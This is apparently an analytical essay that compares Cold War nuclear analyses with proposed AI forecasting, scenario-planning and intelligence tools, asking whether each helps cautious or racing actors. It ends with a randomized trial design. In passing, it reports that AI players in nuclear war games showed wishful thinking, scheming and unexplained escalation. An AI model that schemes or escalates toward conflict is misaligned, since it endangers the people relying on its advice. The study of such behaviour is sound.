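Several White House advisers thought that far fewer would do. But the Air Force wanted many more than it got, Congress supported it, and Kennedy had promised to close the gap. In a 1967 speech, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, instead described the decision as insurance against a possible large Soviet build-up, and said the United States would have built a smaller force if it had known more about Soviet plans. His account flatters the people who made the decision, but it identifies a real limit of the satellites, which could show the launchers that existed in 1961 but not those the Soviets might build by 1965.

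The correction also affected the Soviet Union, which was behind. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones. Some historians think this helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put missiles in Cuba the following year. CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities* says that American forecasts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified estimate posted by The Black Vault. The United States kept building despite its lead and the Soviet Union overtook it in launchers, whereas in the race models a wide lead lets the leader take more care.

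### The price of limiting damage

Under McNamara, the Pentagon divided its nuclear forces by purpose. Assured destruction meant being able to devastate an attacker after absorbing its first strike. Damage limiting meant saving American lives. It included strikes on Soviet weapons, defences against bombers and missiles, and fallout shelters, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

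Glenn Kent writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that when he was an Air Force brigadier general, Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, asked him to compare different ways of limiting damage. In his 1964 study, Kent looked for the cheapest mix of shelters, interceptors and strikes that would save a given share of the population. He then calculated how much the Soviets would have to spend on extra weapons to cancel the benefit. The result was a cost ratio, the dollars of defence needed to offset each dollar of offence.

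Kent concluded that offence had the advantage, and the ratio of defensive spending to the offensive spending needed to offset it got worse the more people the defence was meant to save. At a ratio of 3, if the United States spends $30 billion on defences, the Soviets can restore the original level of damage for $10 billion, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. A richer country can afford an unfavourable ratio up to a point. If its economy is twice the size of its rival's, it can keep up at a ratio of 2 by spending the same share of its income as its rival, but at a ratio of 3 it would have to spend one and a half times that share.

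Other official studies were more hopeful. The Department of Defense's *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* found "substantial promise" in combining attack and defence against one possible Soviet force. It made no calculations for another Soviet force that could still do great damage, on the grounds that the Soviets were unlikely to build one so soon. The Defense Science Board (1966), a panel of Pentagon advisers, argued that even partial protection of American cities would strengthen deterrence by making the Soviets less certain of destroying them.

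McNamara agreed with Kent's conclusion and resisted a nationwide defence against Soviet missiles. The study gave him numbers to support this position, but he had other reasons too. He had earlier favoured aiming at Soviet forces instead of cities, and Air & Space Forces Magazine says it isn't entirely clear why he changed his mind. The magazine mentions that the armed services, especially the Air Force, were using the earlier policy to justify bigger budgets, and that he came to believe the horror of all-out war was the best way to prevent it.

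In June 1967 McNamara tried to explain the problem to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who replied that defence was moral and attack was not. That September, under pressure from Congress and the military, McNamara gave a speech that argued against a large missile defence but announced a small one, officially aimed at China. In 1972 the two governments agreed to strict limits on missile defences.

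Kent's arithmetic restrained spending on defence much more than spending on offence. If extra warheads can defeat a defence cheaply, a country has a reason to buy them when it fears its rival will build a defence. By 1967 the United States had spent about $1.2 billion on ways to get its missiles past Soviet defences, and from 1970 it fitted missiles with several warheads each. The number of American ICBMs stayed at 1,054 for years while the number of warheads rose steeply. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American policy on missile defence and arms control in these years as "many swords, few shields".

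### Team B

In the mid-1970s a board of outside advisers to the president complained that the CIA underrated the Soviet threat. It proposed that outsiders study the same secret files and write a competing estimate. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. One outside panel studied Soviet air defences and another studied Soviet missile accuracy. A third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and became known as Team B.

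Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), accused US intelligence agencies of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It argued that the Soviet Union wanted superiority and was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints extracts from the report with approval, says analysts still make some of the mistakes Team B criticised, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation.

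The agencies had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s. An internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, accepted much of Team B's criticism and agreed that analysts should work harder to understand Soviet motives. But it said that Team B lacked documentation and that its claim of consistent underestimation was "far too simplistic".

Many of Team B's own judgements were wrong. It suggested that the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It described the Soviet economy as large and growing when it was stagnating. The scholar Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had "proved to be wrong".

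One mistake was misreading missing evidence. Team B found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have done so secretly. A failed search should make a weapon seem less likely to exist. If analysts think there is a 20% chance that it exists, and a search would find it half the time if it did, finding nothing should lower their estimate to 11%.

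The choice of Team B's members made such errors harder to catch. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* approved of outside review and found some of the technical criticism valid. But it objected that Team B represented only one segment of opinion. A third team that expected Soviet weakness could have tested both the CIA's assumptions and Team B's. The committee declined to decide which team was right about the Soviet Union.

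The official estimate for 1976 was grimmer than earlier ones, and press leaks made the dispute public that winter. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* argues that hard-liners designed the exercise to end the relaxation of tension with Moscow, and that it provided the intellectual basis for the later arms build-up. Pipes joined Ronald Reagan's White House staff in 1981 and defended the exercise in 1986 in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. But the build-up also followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the deployment of new Soviet missiles, and President Carter had begun raising military spending before Reagan took office.

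### A war game and a climate model

In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a war game called Proud Prophet. The secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part, and the players used real American war plans. According to Paul Bracken, a political scientist and participant, the American side tried limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviets to stop. The Soviet side treated them as an attack and escalated, and the game ended with at least half a billion people dead.

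Bracken says officials then abandoned several ideas for limited nuclear war, and that the administration's public language became calmer. Much of the official record is still secret, so this depends heavily on his account.

That autumn, Carl Sagan and four other scientists announced that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for months. The RAND study *Nuclear winter* summarises their finding that temperatures over much of the Northern Hemisphere might fall far below freezing, even after some fairly small wars. Government scientists were privately reaching similar conclusions. According to a 1983 study at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, described in a National Security Archive text that Portside (2024) reproduces, a full-scale war could cut sunlight by 90% or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C.

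The way Sagan's team publicised its work drew strong criticism. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) compared the publicity arrangements to an attempt to manipulate the stock market. In 1986 other climate scientists published calculations that predicted much milder cooling. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) says that interest faded mainly because the Cold War ended, but also because of impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics.

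Research on nuclear winter shows little sign of having directly affected American policy. The 1985 Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* reports that planners did not consider how much smoke and dust each target would create. The following year the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found no consensus that policy needed to change. The findings could also support responses other than disarmament. *Implications of the nuclear winter thesis*, a 1985 report, considers what they might mean for targeting, weapons modernisation and missile defence as well as arms control. A planner could respond by buying smaller, more accurate warheads that would start fewer fires.

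The effect on leaders' beliefs may have been larger. In a February 1985 interview shown in a Retro Report film, Reagan cited nuclear winter as a reason nobody could win a nuclear war. The physicist Frank von Hippel says in the same film that Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that year, has testified that the idea increased his concern about the arms race.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a class of missiles, but many things besides a war game and a climate study could have led to it. Jones, Blanton and Harper, in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, describe an intelligence report that found relations between the two countries were on a "hair trigger" in 1983. Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons, Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, and large protest movements opposed new missiles. The world's stock of nuclear weapons kept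 growing until about 1986.

### Whether analysis drove or slowed the race

On one view, analysts fed the arms race by making threats vivid. They described the surprise attack an intelligent enemy could launch, and their readers prepared for it whether or not the enemy intended it. Such worst-case planning has a sensible motive, since missiles take years to build and a government that waits for proof of hostile plans may respond too late. But CIA's *Watching the Bear* says that nearly all the effort went into estimating what Soviet forces could do, while judgements about Soviet strategy often remained unstated assumptions.

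Overestimating a rival's arsenal can make an arms race much larger. Suppose two states each want 100 missiles for their own reasons, plus 0.8 for every missile they think the other has. If both count accurately, each stops at 500, because 100 + 0.8 × 500 = 500. If both overestimate the other's arsenal by a fifth, each wants 0.96 missiles for every one the other actually has, and stops at 2,500.

| Missiles wanted per rival missile | Accurate estimates | Estimates 20% too high | Estimates 25% too high |
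|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 each | 2,500 each | No limit |
| 0.4 | 167 each | 192 each | 200 each |

The bottom row helps explain the opposite verdict, that analysis restrained the race by showing that nobody could buy a useful advantage. A state that needs only enough protected missiles to strike back has less reason to match its rival. It wants fewer extra missiles for each one the rival builds, so counting errors do much less harm. RAND's 1956 report made this argument about bombers, and Kent's study gave a related reason not to buy a large missile defence.

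Wohlstetter's reputation illustrates the disagreement. In *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski (2009) present his work as an effort to make nuclear war less likely by making American forces harder to destroy. They also quote Paul Warnke, who had led Carter's arms control agency, complaining that Wohlstetter "believes in learning how to fight with nuclear weapons". The historian Michael Howard credited him with demolishing the idea that Soviet weapons policy was simply a response to American threats. If Howard is right, much of the Soviet build-up would have happened anyway, so both views overstate what American analysis could do.

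The documents suggest that analysis changed what governments bought more clearly than how much they bought. It led governments to move bombers to safer bases and helped keep missile defences small, but it never capped the number of warheads. Milne (2017) distinguishes states that accept lasting mutual vulnerability from those that keep looking for ways to make nuclear war more tolerable. The United States did some of both, limiting its defences while continuing to improve its offensive weapons.

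### Features that went with restraint

The table applies the features from earlier sections, with the two tools from 1983 on separate rows. Its judgements are rough, especially in the last column.

| Tool | Who could use it | Time pressure | What it revealed | Main use | Publicity | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basing study | Air Force and RAND | Low | What the enemy could do | Protecting bombers | Secret | Safer bases, then calls for more missiles |
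| Corona and the 1961 estimate | A government with satellites | High, during the Berlin crisis | Who was ahead | Counting missiles and finding targets | Images secret, result announced | Both sides kept building |
| Kent's study | Pentagon | Low | That an advantage would cost too much | Choosing defences | Secret, argument later public | Small defences, more warheads |
| Team B | Chosen outsiders | A few months | What the enemy might want | Arguing for more weapons | Secret, then leaked | Grimmer estimates |
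| Proud Prophet | Senior officials | High, in a simulated crisis | Disaster for both sides | Testing war plans | Secret | Some plans dropped, by one account |
| Nuclear winter studies | Scientists with a climate model | Low | Disaster for both sides | Warning | Public | Concern, little direct change |

The cost of an analysis doesn't predict whether it encouraged restraint. Team B and the nuclear winter studies were both cheap compared with a satellite, but they pushed policy in opposite directions. Time pressure doesn't predict restraint either, since Proud Prophet's players had to hurry and the game still seems to have made them more careful. Publicity had mixed results. The press spread both Team B's alarm and Sagan's, and the United States may have encouraged the Soviets to catch up by announcing its lead in 1961.

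The kind of information a tool revealed explains its effect better, but only if we separate two kinds of danger. The basing study and Team B warned about the enemy's strength, and a reader could respond by building more. Nuclear winter was a danger from a country's own weapons, even if nobody fired back, and Proud Prophet showed that using a few weapons could lead to the use of nearly all of them. More missiles would not have solved either problem. Kent's study belongs with these two because it made an opportunity look worthless. Information about a rival therefore tended to encourage building, while the information that discouraged it tended to concern the results of a country's own actions.

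The distinction between defence and advantage also needs correcting before it fits. Protecting a bomber base lets a country strike back without making its rival's forces any less useful. Protecting cities can weaken the rival's ability to retaliate, so the rival builds more, even though protecting cities sounds more defensive. Satellites are even harder to classify. Corona's pictures did not stop the build-up in 1961, but later satellites let the two countries check the missile limits they agreed in 1972, a benefit that someone judging the tool in 1965 would have missed.

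These cases can't prove much. Suppose three of the six tools led to some restraint, which is a generous count, and that a feature unrelated to restraint also applied to three of the six. The chance that they would be the same three is 1 in 20. With five independent features to try, the chance that at least one would match is about 23%. The real chance of a false match is higher, because the pattern above depends on categories drawn after the outcomes were known.

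The selection is also biased. These are famous American episodes, and historians remember them partly because something dramatic followed. The Pentagon commissioned many other studies that are rarely cited, including some that may have stopped a weapon at the proposal stage. Soviet planners had their own analysts, and most of their work is much harder to examine, so the American documents show only part of how information affected the arms race.

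## Judging and testing a tool against the criteria

A funder has to judge an AI tool before its release, without the hindsight that makes it easy to sort Cold War studies by their features. Each feature therefore needs a question that someone can answer by reading a price list, checking a log or running an experiment.

| Feature | Question | Evidence that it favours caution | Evidence that it favours racing |
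|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and access | How much worse are the answers on a small budget, and who gets the tool first? | $10 buys nearly the same accuracy as $10,000, and regulators get the tool as early as laboratories do | Accuracy keeps rising with spending, or the developer's own strategists have the tool months before anyone else |
| Patience or speed | Who gains more, users with an hour or users with a week? | Users with a week | Users with an hour |
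| Risks or opportunities | What do users do after seeing the output? | They find dangers in their own projects and stop or repair them | They see a rival's strength or a new opening and speed up |
| Defence or advantage | Who can act on a finding, and how fast? | The owner of a weakness can repair it before anyone can exploit it | Outsiders can exploit it first |
| Truth | Does the tool persuade people of true claims more easily than false ones? | A clear advantage for true claims, even on questions that users can't check | Little or no advantage |
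| Publicity | Do rivals see the finding, and know that the others have seen it? | All of them get a warning about a shared danger at once | One customer gets it privately, or everyone learns that the race is close |

Evidence about a tool's users is better than evidence about the tool alone, because a tool's own accuracy is an unreliable guide to how much it helps them. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident.

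Better beliefs may not lead to the intended action either. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied caseworkers who received predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed. The predictions were meant to direct effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their beliefs and their behaviour, but not in the way intended.

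A similar tool worked better in child protection. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. But these supervisors presumably wanted to protect children, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a warning they would benefit from ignoring.

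Evaluators should also define success before they start. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend systems in 23 contests. The defenders patched flaws 54.3% of the time, while the attackers got in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when a defence counted only if the system also stayed available, and to 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers'. An evaluator who chose the measure afterwards could have reported either a clear advantage for defence or none.

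### Superforecasting on demand

Forethought warns that its three February 2026 designs "could empower unsavoury actors as much as or more than society at large". It expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, because the tools may take time to learn and need large budgets for inference compute.

The forecaster turns an everyday question into precise ones and estimates a probability for each. For example, "How good will British AI be in two years?" might become "How will the best British model rank on a named test in two years?" The user could help choose the precise questions and let the forecaster search private files. The forecaster would explain the answers and how they might differ from what the user had in mind. It might also warn users about subjects where its record is weak.

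The design does fairly well on cost, since AI forecasts are cheap and extra spending soon adds little accuracy. But fast answers suit users in a hurry, and private files favour large organisations. The developer can detect errors on questions that resolve within months, but not on questions about distant dangers.

People usually consult such a tool privately, which is also a problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) discusses many people privately consulting one authoritative source, and different AI models making the same errors. Competing laboratories could then share an error without the common knowledge that a public warning provides.

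The main difficulty is that the tool would answer almost any question. It works like the fault finder when a user asks whether a planned system will escape its restrictions, and like the project planner when a user asks which training method will work soonest. The question about British AI is partly about who is ahead.

Users may also misread forecasts that compare two courses of action. FutureSearch, which works on AI forecasting, points out that the gap between two conditional forecasts shows a correlation, which may not be the effect of the action. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful and have a 4% chance of an accident, while the rest are careless and have a 20% chance. Pausing doesn't change the risk at either kind, but 80% of careful laboratories pause and only 20% of careless ones do. An accurate forecaster would then give a 7.2% chance of an accident at a laboratory that pauses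 and 16.8% at one that doesn't. A cautious laboratory that took this gap to be the effect of pausing might pause for months without reducing its risk.

### Automated scenario planning

Forethought's scenario planner simulates a proposed action in a given situation hundreds of times, with AI models as the players and another model as "game master". Before the runs, it fills in missing details and lets the user choose between options. Afterwards, it reports how often each outcome occurred and what caused it. The user can then change an assumption and ask what would have happened.

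Forethought would also like the planner to search for and flag unlikely outcomes with large effects, which helps users avoid disasters, and points where a small change could swing the result. Knowing those points also helps anyone planning to gain at other people's expense.

The planner is harder to check than the forecaster. Nobody can test a scenario about 2030 until 2030. A bias in the game master would affect every run, so hundreds of runs could give the same wrong answer. Developers can test the method on historical cases or compare its near-term results with expert forecasts, but Forethought accepts that neither fully solves the problem.

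The choice of model also matters. In Payne's nuclear games, GPT-5.2 tended towards wishful thinking and Gemini towards scheming, so a planner could give different advice depending on which model played the rival. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a crisis game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows why such players escalate.

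Early users are likely to include competing states. Elbaum and Panter report that developers are already building language-model applications to help senior security officials plan scenarios. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame with NATO defence attachés, held to explore whether AI could act as a realistic adversary in a crisis.

Automation may also remove the most valuable part of the exercise. A reader with scenario-planning experience, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, argues that much of the benefit comes from getting the relevant people in a room to think about the future. If a computer returns four options, decision-makers may lose practice at imagining others, and people who know the situation well can't add what they know. Cautious organisations have the most to lose, because they are the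 ones that would have taken the time for these discussions.

### Automated open-source intelligence

The third design uses a database about people and organisations. When a reader clicks on a reported statement or action, the tool returns about a page of likely motives and hidden facts.

One suggested version would help readers judge disputes. If a company blamed a foreign state for a hack and its competitors blamed an insider, the tool might estimate a 23% chance that it was the state and a 77% chance that it was an insider. It would show the evidence for each and let readers enter their own starting assumptions.

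The tool could help regulators and the public a great deal if it were applied to a laboratory's claim that its system is safe. Forethought thinks public information leaves so much room for improvement that the tool would do good even though some users have better private sources, but it isn't confident of this and suggests stress-testing the idea. Because plausible theories are easy to generate, Forethought recommends starting with subjects such as company earnings, where it eventually becomes clear which explanations were right.

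Publishing a tool's findings in a newsletter or on a neutral website with open methods favours cautious actors. But the tool's database could also rank laboratories by how close they are to a breakthrough, or show one of them which of its rival's researchers are unhappy. So the verdict depends mostly on what the tool reports about competitors.

### A public hazard monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much simpler tool. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

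The monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Two OpenAI models, one small and one larger, sort events about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They also classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. For example, if two of the three articles about an "incident" describe a hazard, the event is relabelled a hazard. The OECD analyses about 1,000 events a day, but puts the number that qualify at about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

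Anyone can read the monitor's results, and they cover harm rather than which laboratory is ahead, so the monitor is unlikely to help a laboratory that is racing its rivals. However, a report of an accident may reveal something about a rival's abilities.

The monitor probably doesn't restrain racing actors much either. It covers only what the press reports, so it misses failures that laboratories keep secret, and the OECD doesn't independently verify the articles. The totals are also easy to misread. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the monitor's data, reports that the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI-related events is stable. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is falling relative to others. That may be because journalists have turned to other topics, not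 because there is less harm.

### The verdicts

The table judges the three designs as Forethought describes them, without extra restrictions. "Mixed" means that a feature could favour either kind of actor.

| | Forecaster | Scenario planner | Open-source intelligence | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and access | Mixed | Racing | Mixed | Caution |
| Patience or speed | Racing | Racing | Mixed | Mixed |
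| Risks or opportunities | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Caution |
| Defence or advantage | Mixed | Racing | Mixed | Caution |
| Truth | Caution on short-range questions | Unknown | Unknown | Mixed |
| Publicity | Racing | Racing | Caution if published | Caution |
| **Overall** | No clear tilt | Leans towards racing | Leans towards caution if public | Caution, but a small effect |
| **Confidence** | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
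| **Deciding feature** | Which questions it answers | The search for leverage | Whether it reveals who is ahead | It openly reports harm |

Confidence is low for all three designs because the verdicts are based mostly on descriptions and on experiments with related tools. The monitor exists and has published methods, but no trial has compared its effects on cautious and racing readers.

### Why the scores don't add up

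A funder can go badly wrong by giving a tool one point for each feature that favors caution and minus one for each that favors racing, then adding up the results. Suppose an intelligence tool gets five points for caution and loses one because it publishes who is ahead, for a total of four. Each of the five good features lowers the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, or 10 in all.

The tool can be tested in the race model in which the best score always wins, using two teams with capabilities of 1 and 0.8, an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the tool reveals the gap of 0.2, the chance rises to 80%, so the single bad feature adds 30 percentage points of risk and outweighs the other five. If the capabilities were 1.4 and 0.4 instead, revealing the gap would lower the risk from 30% to zero, and the supposedly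 bad feature would be the tool's best. If luck played a larger part in the race, revealing a near-tie would do less harm.

Whether one feature is good or bad can also depend on the tool's other features. For example, a low price is good if the tool finds faults but may be bad if it plans projects. Weighting the scores doesn't solve this, because a fixed weight would count a low price in the same direction for both tools.

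It is safer to begin with three questions that can each stop a release:

- Could the tool reveal a near-tie in a race where a small lead decides the winner?
- Could it give attackers a usable finding before the owner can respond?
- Could it falsely reassure people about a danger that they have no way to check?

If the answer to any of them is yes, the builder should change that part of the tool before anyone weighs the remaining features.

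### A trial with two briefs

An experiment could directly test whether a tool helps cautious actors more than racing ones. Researchers would randomly give each participant a cautious or a racing brief, then separately randomize who gets the tool, creating four groups. Because the briefs are assigned at random, cautious participants won't differ systematically from racing ones in skill or experience with AI.

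Fernández Domingos and Han's race game would be a good starting point. In the original, a player's unsafe moves put only that player's payoff at risk. For this purpose, they should instead raise the chance of a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings. Participants given the cautious brief might earn $20 for avoiding a disaster and $5 for winning, with the amounts reversed for those given the racing brief. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly suggests that researchers could pay participants in a way that mimics a malicious actor's motives.

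Researchers would record goal attainment, which is how close participants come to the best possible score on their own brief, and risk taken, which is the chance of disaster that their moves create. Researchers can calculate this chance from the rules, so a lucky escape doesn't count as caution. A hypothetical set of results shows why both measures are necessary.

| | No tool | With the tool | Change |
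|---|---|---|---|
| Goal attainment, cautious brief | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Goal attainment, racing brief | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| Risk taken, cautious brief | 6% | 4% | −2 points |
| Risk taken, racing brief | 20% | 23% | +3 points |

The difference in differences is the cautious group's change minus the racing group's. For goal attainment it is +3, so the cautious group gains more. For risk it is −5 points, which is also in the desired direction, but when one cautious and one racing player meet, the total risk they add rises from 26 points to 27. The trial should therefore report this total as well as the two differences.

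A second stage could randomly assign pairs so that neither player, one player or both have the tool. This would show how players react to a rival who has it, which matters because players in the original game often responded to an unsafe move with one of their own.

### How many people the trial needs

Comparing two uplifts takes many more participants than measuring one. If each cell has *n* people and scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, each cell's average has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. The difference in differences combines four such averages, so its standard error is 2*σ*/√*n*.

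*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, at the usual 5% significance threshold. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two uplifts, 0.3*σ* must equal 2.8 × 2*σ*/√*n*, so *n* is about 350 people in each group, or 1,400 in total. A simple comparison of people with and without the tool would need only about 350 people in total to detect an effect of the same size.

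*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which increases the numbers further.

| Difference between the two uplifts | People per cell, 5% threshold | People per cell, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 125 | 210 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 350 | 590 |
| 0.15 standard deviations | 1,400 | 2,370 |

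Such a trial can easily have too few participants. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* notes that the right size depends on whether researchers want to test two treatments in one study or detect how they interact. A trial sized for the tool's average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting an uplift gap half as large. If it found a significant gap, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true size.

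A practice round without the tool can reduce the number of participants needed. If practice scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, adjusting for them cuts the number needed per cell from 350 to about 180. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses a related design in which people make a plan on one day and improve it with AI on the next. The second day's gain could come partly from having more time, so some participants should revise their plans without AI.

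Players tested in pairs influence each other, so two of them provide less information than two people tested separately. Testing each player against a scripted rival avoids this, but also removes the reactions that make a race dangerous.

A test could give a false result if participants secretly use other chatbots. Suppose the tool and an ordinary chatbot each give both groups an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations. If 40% of the racing participants without the tool secretly use a chatbot, but only 10% of the cautious ones do, the measured uplifts are 0.30 and 0.45. The tool then appears to help cautious participants more, by 0.15 standard deviations, although it helps both groups equally. Racing participants have more reason to cheat, so researchers should block other AI systems and check the logs.

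### The nearest existing trials

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined cautious and racing briefs with access to a tool, though several come close in one respect.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks, with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. It blocked AI on both the devices and the network for the internet-only group, which is a good model for preventing secret use. But all participants had the same goal, and a trial of that size could reliably detect only a simple effect of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

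*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) studied incentives in a creative task, with four randomised groups of 50. With groups of that size, a trial can reliably detect a difference between how much a tool helps cautious participants and how much it helps racing ones only if the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared three kinds of AI help with none in a bargaining game and measured gains to the group as well as to individuals. A race trial also needs to measure group gains, but the participants in this game were not told to act cautiously or to race.

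In two crisis simulations described by the VCU Wilder School, Christopher Whyte gave military and policy professionals either no AI, an AI adviser or an AI with authority to decide. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran randomised crisis games with players who had at least ten years' national security experience. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, so they offer a precedent for testing position information.

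An expanded version of Costello's conspiracy experiments, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), varied the AI's goal instead of the user's. As before, true arguments had no consistent advantage in changing beliefs. But a trial that measured only beliefs would have missed that arguments against conspiracies had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while arguments in favour had little effect.

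A race trial would have its own limits. There may not be 1,400 people who make strategy for leading AI laboratories, so most participants would be students or members of the public playing for small sums. Researchers could check whether a smaller group of professionals behaves similarly, but they couldn't precisely estimate that group's uplift gap. A large sample also wouldn't make up for an unrealistic game. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that strength in one aspect of a trial doesn't cancel weakness in another.

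### How verdicts go wrong

Actors may describe themselves as cautious when they aren't. In the earlier screening example, the fifth of applicants who were racing was enough to cancel the benefit from everyone else. An assessor should therefore ask what each customer has given up for safety, and how anyone outside the company could confirm it.

A verdict can also become outdated, because people find new uses for a tool after its release. For example, a laboratory could connect an accident forecaster to its research software and use it to plan experiments. Builders should repeat the assessment whenever they add a major source of data, admit a new group of customers or replace the underlying model, because a trial of one version provides little evidence about the next.

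Another error is to compare a new tool with no AI. Most people in 2026 already have a chatbot, so this comparison exaggerates what the tool adds. Suppose that, compared with no AI, the tool gives cautious users 0.5 standard deviations of uplift and racing users 0.2, a gap of 0.3. If an ordinary chatbot already gives them 0.4 and 0.2, the new tool increases the gap by only 0.1. Detecting an increase that small would take more than 3,100 people per cell.

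Rival products can also undo a safeguard. Racing users may respond to a mandatory delay by switching to a competitor's planner, and an evaluator who records them as getting no uplift will make the safeguard look better than it is. Evaluators should find out what people use after they leave the tool.

### What a builder or funder can change

Builders can improve each design without making it less accurate. The forecaster could publish its answers about shared dangers, list a project's possible harms before its chance of success, and decline to rank competitors. It could also warn users when a conditional forecast might reflect the kind of laboratory that pauses rather than the effect of pausing.

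A scenario planner could ask participants to write down their own options before it shows any. It could then run the same situation with several models playing the rival and report where the models disagree. A builder could also limit the search for leverage to points where a small change would prevent a disaster, although users would still find some other leverage points by changing assumptions themselves. An intelligence tool could report whether laboratories are keeping to an agreed limit and give those laboratories a chance to correct errors.

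How a tool is used also depends on who introduces it. Forethought notes that an organisation adopts such a tool only if some person or group inside it is willing to risk their reputation and resources on it. In an AI company, that might be the safety team or the product team. A builder who works with the safety team and designs reports for decisions about whether to release a system will probably get more cautious uses from the same underlying model, though the product team may still ask for access later.

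Funders have more influence before they pay. They could release part of a grant for a prototype and the rest only after an outside group has answered the three stopping questions. They could also require the builder to publish the results of any trial, even if they show that the tool favours racing.

The trial needn't be expensive. Paying 1,400 people $20 each would cost $28,000. If the 700 who have the tool each make ten forecasts at $1.40 per forecast, the AI fees add $9,800. Staff and software would cost more than that, but a funder could spread the expense across several tools by testing them with the same game.
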